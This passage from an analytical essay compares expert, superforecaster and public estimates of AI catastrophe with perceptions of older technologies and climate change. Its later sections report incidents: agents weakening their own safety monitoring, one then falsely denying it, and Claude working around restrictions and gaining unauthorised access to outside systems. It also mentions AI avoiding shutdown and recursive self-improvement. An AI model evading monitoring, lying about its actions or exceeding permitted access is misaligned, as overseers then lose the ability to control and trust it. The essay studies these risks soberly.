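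The answers also depend on whether the experts surveyed build AI or study its dangers, so a survey of AI researchers in general cannot replace one of risk specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the risk experts' most common choices after weapons and cyberattacks were the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent), and 21.6 percent chose AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In O'Donovan's survey, only 3.9 percent of researchers named concentrated power. The risk experts could pick three items from a list, while the researchers had to write down one, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

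Pew's and O'Donovan's expert surveys both date from 2024, so they are also older than the latest public polls. Associated Press journalists Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. It is unknown whether ordinary researchers have also become more worried.

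### Does the public dread an AI catastrophe?

In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to McClain and Park. Most of the rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were mainly concerned went from 38 to 52 percent. The overall share has hardly changed since, but among people under 30 it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

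As with mobile phones, many people evidently worry about AI and use it anyway. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16 percent expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on themselves, with 31 percent expecting a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one.

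These figures do not show what people fear about AI. The question published by Pew Research Center (2026) refers to "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Someone thinking of chatbots in schools or automated job interviews could reasonably answer "concerned" without considering human extinction.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults. In it, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a very or extremely important priority, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" can also mean that a bank employee checks an automated loan decision, so support for it is not clear evidence of a fear that AI will escape control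 altogether.

Brauner's study asked about such outcomes directly. The table gives the average ratings for four of the most alarming statements and for all 71 together:

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
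| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

The public thought all four outcomes were more likely than the experts did. For loss of control, the public's average was on the "will happen" side of the scale and the experts' average was on the opposite side. This is the best evidence in these surveys that the public overrates the danger of AI catastrophe by the experts' standard.

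This evidence is still fairly weak. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. The public also gave answers nearer the middle of the scale on most subjects. For example, it rated criminal misuse of AI as less likely than the experts did (68 against 91). A habit of giving moderate answers lowers people's ratings of likely events and raises their ratings of unlikely ones. That could explain some of the gap over the destruction of humanity, but it cannot explain why the two groups fell on opposite sides of the midpoint for loss of control.

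The risk ratings are even harder to interpret. The public gave 27 of the other statements a higher risk rating than the destruction of humanity, including AI supervising people's private lives (67) and deciding whom to hire or dismiss (58). People may have rated the destruction of humanity lower because they thought it unlikely or did not take the statement seriously. The public gave it an average value of −43 and the experts gave it −81, although Brauner's team describes the public as the more negative group. The public rated its risk 12 points higher than the experts did, slightly less than the average difference of 15 points for all the statements. The ratings therefore show a general wariness of AI but no particular fear of the destruction of humanity.

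### Warnings that move people to act

Fear of a disaster might also show in how people respond to warnings. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person therefore saw a typical message three or four times.

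Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The researchers had no obvious reason to want the extinction warnings to fail, since they take the danger seriously themselves and come from advocacy and communications organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation. The British study that Andrew Ng cites found the same pattern.

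The method compares messages only with each other, so a message that comes last may still move some people. Each theme had just three messages, so one badly worded message could drag down the whole theme, as happened with mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although an attack with such weapons is one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

People may also fail to act on a warning even though it frightens them. Trippenbach's team suggests three explanations: people avoid distressing reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. If the first is right, some people ignored the extinction messages because the messages frightened them. The other two imply that the messages did not frighten people much, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

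Other findings by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the fear is common but not pressing. They cite polls in which about 60 percent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 60 percent worried about AI's effects on relationships and 57 percent about its effects on jobs. But when asked to rank the world's problems, people put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

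### The case for calling AI a dread technology

The surveys give some support to the view that AI, like nuclear power and GM food, is a technology the public fears more than experts do. In the United States, Britain and Germany, the public is more negative about AI than the people who study or build it, and the difference remains when men are compared with men and women with women. The public considers loss of control and the end of humanity more likely than the experts in the German study do. Public concern also rose sharply in 2023 and has stayed high while millions of people have become familiar with the technology.

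In Brauner's study, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts and as researchers found for older technologies. The correlation was −0.64 for the public but only −0.30 for the experts. Perceived benefits predicted people's overall view of AI about three times as strongly as perceived risks among the experts, and about twice as strongly among the public.

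Trust is also low, and Slovic linked low trust to the fear of nuclear power. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. It found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. In Gottfried's survey, about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

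Whether AI is a technology the public fears more than experts do depends on how the two groups rate its dangers, but the widest gaps in these surveys are over its benefits. The public is more worried than experts about jobs and human contact, about as worried about false information, and less worried about some kinds of bias and surveillance. The evidence on catastrophe is limited to a few ratings, each by about 25 academics.

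General attitudes also do not show how likely people think a catastrophe is. An AI researcher who sees a 90 percent chance that AI will bring great prosperity and a 10 percent chance that it will kill most of humanity could honestly tell a pollster that AI will probably have a positive effect. A cashier who expects to lose her job to AI, but has never thought a catastrophe possible, would say the effect will be negative. Pew would count the researcher as positive about AI and the cashier as negative, although only the researcher thinks a catastrophe is possible.

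## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by experts, superforecasters and the public

Respondents to a forecasting survey give a probability and a date, so their answers can distinguish a researcher who expects prosperity but fears a catastrophe from a member of the public who expects neither. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). As noted earlier, in May and June 2026 the median probability given for an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

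Lay people expected far deadlier nuclear accidents than experts did, but with AI catastrophe the public is calmer than the experts. An event could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone, though, if it cost enough money. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Multiplying those odds by the experts' median chance that it happens at all gives a chance of about 31 percent by that year.

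The public may give a lower figure partly because it expects less of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an earlier round of the panel, in April and May. Panellists predicted when AI would reach an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Panellists also rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months before, experts gave an average rating of 8.06 and the public gave 7.25.

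People who doubt that AI will become very capable have less reason to expect either disasters or great benefits from it. Among the public, 42 percent thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. The superforecasters were also the group most likely to expect a deadly or costly accident.

The panel includes about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom were unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the American population, but weighting cannot correct for their unusual willingness to fill in long forecasting surveys.

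### Slow and rapid progress

The panel also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The experts considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The overall figures below assume neither scenario. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also asked four leading AI models for forecasts.

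| Source of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The typical expert sees a 1 in 20 chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and a 1 in 10 chance if AI advances quickly. Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Experts and superforecasters saw a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

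The experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 10 percent by 2100. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

It is harder to say how likely the experts think rapid progress is. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* points out that an earlier LEAP report described a figure as the probability of rapid progress, when the question had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a panellist sees a 30 percent chance of rapid progress and is sure that everyone will recognise whether it has happened. The most likely share of "rapid" votes is then zero, so the panellist could reasonably answer zero. The mistake doesn't affect the conditional forecasts in the table, because people made those assuming a given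 scenario.

The AI models gave higher figures than the experts for 2050 and 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, so these numbers deserve some weight. But nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, and the models' answers may partly repeat the many earlier human estimates in their training text.

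### The tournament of 2022

The best-known disagreement between experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields, forecast dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts finished with much higher medians than the superforecasters:

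| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, almost twice their figure for AI. But forecasters can think a disaster is unlikely and still think the world spends too little on preventing it. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

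The gap came partly from disagreement about how powerful AI would become. When the superforecasters assumed that AI as capable as people would exist by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1 percent, still a third of the experts' figure.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about the evidence that others will find convincing. It also rewards knowing what other forecasters think, which may have little to do with knowledge of AI. The experts who best predicted others' forecasts gave much lower estimates of risk than other experts did, often by a factor of ten.

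Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 short-range questions that now have answers, out of 172 questions in the tournament. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

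Later forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts were more accurate, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly more progress than occurred.

These results weaken one reason for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates, since some of them had dismissed the excitement about AI as another round of hype. They do not show that the experts are right about catastrophe, because a forecaster may misjudge how fast a technology will advance and still be right that people will keep it under control. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about technologies for making green hydrogen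 and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

There is a reasonable case for trusting either the superforecasters or the experts more. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a few years, where base rates are often a good guide. AI catastrophe has no agreed reference class, and judging it may require technical knowledge. But whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity also depends on war, politics and how governments respond, and computer scientists have no special skill in predicting those.

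By 2026 the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5 percent, down from 12 percent in the tournament. Different people answered each time, so the drop does not show that experts have become less worried. The tournament drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

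### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They read, argued and forecast together for eight weeks in an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement.

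At the start of the project, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed. Haste was not the main reason either, since the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

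The two sides agreed about much of the future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental tasks. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group pointed to the many large mammals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents.

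The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if the answer were yes, and the other side would worry less if it were no. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

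The definition of existential catastrophe also kept the sceptics' estimates low. It covered extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or an economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI system could seize power permanently without meeting this definition. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median estimate was 40 percent in the worried group and 30 percent among the sceptics.

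The gap between 20 percent and 0.12 percent exaggerates the general difference between experts and superforecasters, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the worried experts. The finding that people barely changed their forecasts is more informative, because it suggests that more discussion alone would not bring the forecasts together.

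### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences answered a survey by AI Impacts, a research project in California. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future, so this outcome differs from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

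The AI Impacts team gave different wordings of the question to random groups of respondents, and the wording affected the answers. The median rose from 5 to 10 percent when the question named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems. If the groups had the same beliefs, the median should not have risen, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5 percent.

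Forecasts of AI's abilities were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, they gave the same chance only by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Estimates of catastrophe risk based on these dates could be quite different depending on which question they use.

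Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Half of those gave an estimate of 5 percent or more, so we know that only about 7.5 percent of everyone contacted holds that view. The real share is almost certainly higher, but how much higher depends on why the others did not reply. AI Impacts got similar results from 738 researchers in 2022, when the response rate was 17 percent. That makes a fluke unlikely, but the same kinds of people may have refused both times.

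In January 2024 Scientific American published an article arguing that the survey exaggerated apocalyptic risks. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, complained that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. Critics also pointed to the project's links to effective altruism. The survey team replied that its invitation had revealed little about the questions and that it had offered payment, which gave people without strong views on extinction a reason to respond. This answers part of the criticism, since researchers could not have stayed away because of questions they had not seen. But some may have recognised the project's name and decided whether to take part on that basis, and the questions may have influenced the people who did answer.

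A median of 5 percent is compatible with O'Donovan's finding that only about 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may worry more about a likelier harm, such as disinformation. More than half of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought that false information, authoritarian control and growing inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5 percent or more.

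Researchers' views may have changed since these surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. That is an opinion about policy, though, and researchers could hold it because they worry about cyberattacks, job losses or extinction.

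### Which specialists answer

People who study the dangers of AI more closely tend to give higher estimates of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, most of whom did not know the term "instrumental convergence". Those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety research. Learning about the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to seek them out. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right, and 111 volunteers may not be typical of the field.

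People who work on preventing a catastrophe give estimates among the highest. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety before they attended. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine gave 70 percent or more.

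Few people who think the risk is negligible would make a career of preventing it or be invited to such a meeting. One critic complained that the guests came mainly from a single intellectual circle and that some had read influential memos before answering. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, and one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent and attributed most of the danger to disempowerment. The survey helps show what safety specialists think, but it can't show what a neutral expert would conclude from the same arguments.

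Individual estimates attract more attention than any of these surveys. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 percent. According to SmarterArticles, he meant within ten years. The LEAP experts, by contrast, saw only a 2 percent chance of an event that would kill even a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger is well placed to know what the newest models can do, but he is one person, and his job is to look for dangers.

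"P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for such estimates, but some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include outcomes that people would survive, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The threshold can affect an estimate as much as the choice of expert. In the study that asked 272 experts to rank 24 risks from AI, they judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic" outcomes if business continued as usual. But their threshold for a catastrophe was far below the 800 million deaths in the LEAP question, so comparing the two headline numbers would greatly exaggerate the disagreement.

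### Why the public's probabilities are fragile

Polls that ask the public for the probability of extinction often produce high numbers. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that the median American gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, though the most common answer was only about 1 percent. Many respondents evidently thought extinction very unlikely, but enough others gave high figures to raise the median.

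Such answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5 percent when the tournament's organisers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and changed the example probabilities. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. By comparison, the change in the influenza question described earlier, from a rate to a total number of deaths, altered estimates only about 65-fold.

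Very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 1 percent because it is the smallest whole number above zero, or 5 percent because it sounds small. Odds make it easy to write a very large denominator, and examples of rare events suggest that a large one is appropriate. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment does not show which had more effect. It also does not show that people really believe the probability is 1 in 15 million, since many had probably never thought about the number before taking the survey.

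Experts respond to such cues too. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5 percent, which may have drawn participants towards that figure. But in the AI Impacts survey, naming a cause only doubled researchers' median estimate. Experts' numbers are rough, while the public's may reflect little more than how the question was asked.

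People also struggle to forecast less strange subjects. In the check on the tournament's short-range questions, a group of educated members of the public scored as badly as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

It is therefore impossible to say whether the public rates an AI catastrophe as more or less likely than experts do. When people answer in percentages, the public's 15 percent estimate for extinction, found by Rethink Priorities, is well above the LEAP experts' 5 percent for a less rare event. If the public answered in odds, its estimate would be far below the experts'. The LEAP question about 50 deaths provides stronger evidence, because all three groups answered the same question and a probability of 35 or 62 percent does not require anyone to think about tiny numbers.

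Asking people to compare AI with other dangers avoids some of these difficulties. Rethink Priorities describes polls in which the public worried considerably less about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change. Chapman University's 2026 survey suggests that the order may have changed since then, although its finding concerned AI's effects on politics and the economy, not catastrophe.

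## How AI compares with the four cases and with climate change

The forecasts do not show whether experts or the public worry more about an AI catastrophe, so they are not enough to determine whether AI belongs with the older cases. The table below compares other features of the hazards and adds climate change, which worried scientists more than the public.

| | Nuclear power | GM food | Mobile phones | Grey goo | Climate change | Advanced AI |
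|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm first | Scientists and local campaigners | Geneticists, then campaigners | The public | An advocate of the technology | Scientists | Computing pioneers and novelists |
| Do insiders share it? | Few | Few | A minority | Few | Nearly all | Many, but they are divided |
| Main evidence | Accident records, dose models | Feeding trials, disease rates | Studies of users, animal experiments | Physical theory | Measured trend, agreed mechanism | Tests, incidents, theoretical argument |
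| Experts' worry as evidence came in | Stayed fairly low | Shrank | Shrank for most | Shrank without a test | Grew | Grew for some |
| Does the hazard keep changing? | Slowly | Crop by crop | Slowly | Nobody has built it | Yes, along a predicted path | Yes, within months |
| How much the economy depends on it | Moderately | Heavily in some countries | Very heavily | Not at all | Very heavily (on fossil fuels) | More each year |

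### Who worried first, and whether insiders agree

Experts were among the first to worry about most of these hazards, including some that later became examples of public overreaction. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some genetic engineering experiments, because a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Scientists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California the next year. The feared infections never appeared, and by the early 1980s the US government had relaxed most of its rules. Berg's group was worried about laboratory microbes, not food, but the episode shows that fears first raised by specialists can also fade.

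Nuclear power also had early critics with technical training. In 1976 three engineers resigned from the reactor maker General Electric to campaign against it. Mobile phones are the exception. Fear of them took off in January 1993, when David Reynard, a Florida man, went on American television and blamed his wife's phone for the brain tumour that had killed her. Most of the research came afterwards.

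The origin of the alarm about AI is disputed. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, and in particular to Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that machines would soon surpass human intelligence and might eliminate humanity. They think it a scandal that such ideas still shape the debate. But an idea's origin does not show whether it is true, and this idea is older than Vinge's novels. Vinge was also a computer scientist, and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control eventually.

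The main reason to doubt that AI belongs with the four older technologies is that insiders are worried too. Few nuclear engineers or plant geneticists share the public's fears about their technologies, and Eric Drexler himself came to call grey goo an obsolete distraction. In AI, some of the most eminent researchers are among the most worried, and the typical researcher surveyed puts the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at roughly 1 in 20.

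However, experts agree less about AI than about climate change. Nearly all climate scientists accept that human activity is warming the planet, but AI researchers are divided over whether the danger exists. Another difference is that many of the people warning about AI also build it, whereas climate scientists study the atmosphere and do not sell oil.

### The evidence behind concern about the climate

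Climate scientists can point to a measured trend. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The concentration was about 315 parts per million then and about 425 in 2024. Air bubbles in old ice show that it was about 280 before industrialisation, and the world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since then.

They also agree on the mechanism. Sunlight passes through carbon dioxide easily, but the gas absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the warm ground sends back towards space. Physicists have known this since the 1850s. A standard approximation gives the extra heat that the Earth retains, in watts per square metre, when the concentration rises from C₀ to C:

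extra heat = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

A rise in carbon dioxide from 280 to 425 parts per million traps about 2.2 watts of extra heat per square metre. The resulting warming is harder to estimate, because clouds and water vapour respond to it. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

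The theory also makes predictions that could have failed. Warming caused by greenhouse gases should cool the upper atmosphere, whereas warming caused by a brighter sun should heat it. The upper atmosphere has cooled. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after correcting for the modellers' mistaken guesses about future emissions.

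AI has no equivalent of either the trend or the mechanism. The nearest thing to Keeling's curve is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's abilities were still growing fast but had become harder to measure. The time horizon measures ability, but the disputed claim is about harm, and no formula converts hours of software work into a probability of catastrophe.

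Even as a measure of ability, the time horizon is less reliable than a count of molecules. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the calculation. The blogger could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time. The horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short if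 METR's testers were unusually slow or fast.

The evidence on whether a hazard exists is much better for climate change than for AI, but the evidence on whether the hazard could kill a tenth of humanity is only somewhat better. Climate scientists agree about the warming and much of the damage it does, but they do not agree that it could kill that many people. Estimates of that risk depend on famine, migration and war, which equations for infrared radiation cannot predict.

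### What AI tests and incidents show

AI has a record of misbehaviour, most of it recent. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). That month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its model Claude had worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases did minimal harm.

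A few earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

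Anthropic also published how many records it had searched, which few developers do. It looked through about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as bad. One could try to calculate an accident rate from this, as researchers do for reactors, but the answer depends on which transcripts count:

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
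| Those flagged for closer review, mostly for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| The first search, of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |

The highest rate is about 2,500 times the lowest. A reactor-year is a sensible unit because any running reactor could melt down. But a model with no connection to the outside world cannot break into anyone's computer, so its transcripts provide little evidence about that risk. The four incidents are also not independent, because they shared a cause, much as one tsunami disabled several reactors at Fukushima. The first search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

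Even a well-defined rate would not reassure people the way the reactor record does. Reactor cores have melted and released radioactive material more than once, as people feared, and researchers could study how many people were harmed. The catastrophe that people fear from AI has not happened, but both sides would have predicted that, because those who worry about AI mostly expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's.

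The incidents do not establish that a catastrophe is coming either. An agent may do the same thing to a monitoring system whether it has misread an instruction or is trying to escape oversight, and the two explanations have very different implications. OpenAI thinks its cases may be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. For such behaviour to kill hundreds of millions of people, AI would also have to be able to do great damage, and people would have to fail to stop it. No incident so far has tested either condition.

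Some people see the incidents mainly as evidence of carelessness. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), a piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the real problem in the hacking cases was poor security. They add that talk of "rogue models" shifts the blame from companies to their products. The configuration error in Anthropic's tests supports their point about security. But carelessness and dangerous behaviour can both be present, just as investigators of Chernobyl blamed the operators, the managers and the reactor's design. Gebru and Bender also say that AI's recent mathematical results were less original than they looked. That claim now looks weak, because in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

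### Evidence that the companies control

Outsiders depend on AI companies for much of the evidence. The clearest example concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. If this happened quickly, people would have less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

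*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, concludes that full self-improvement could be less than a year away and would probably go badly.

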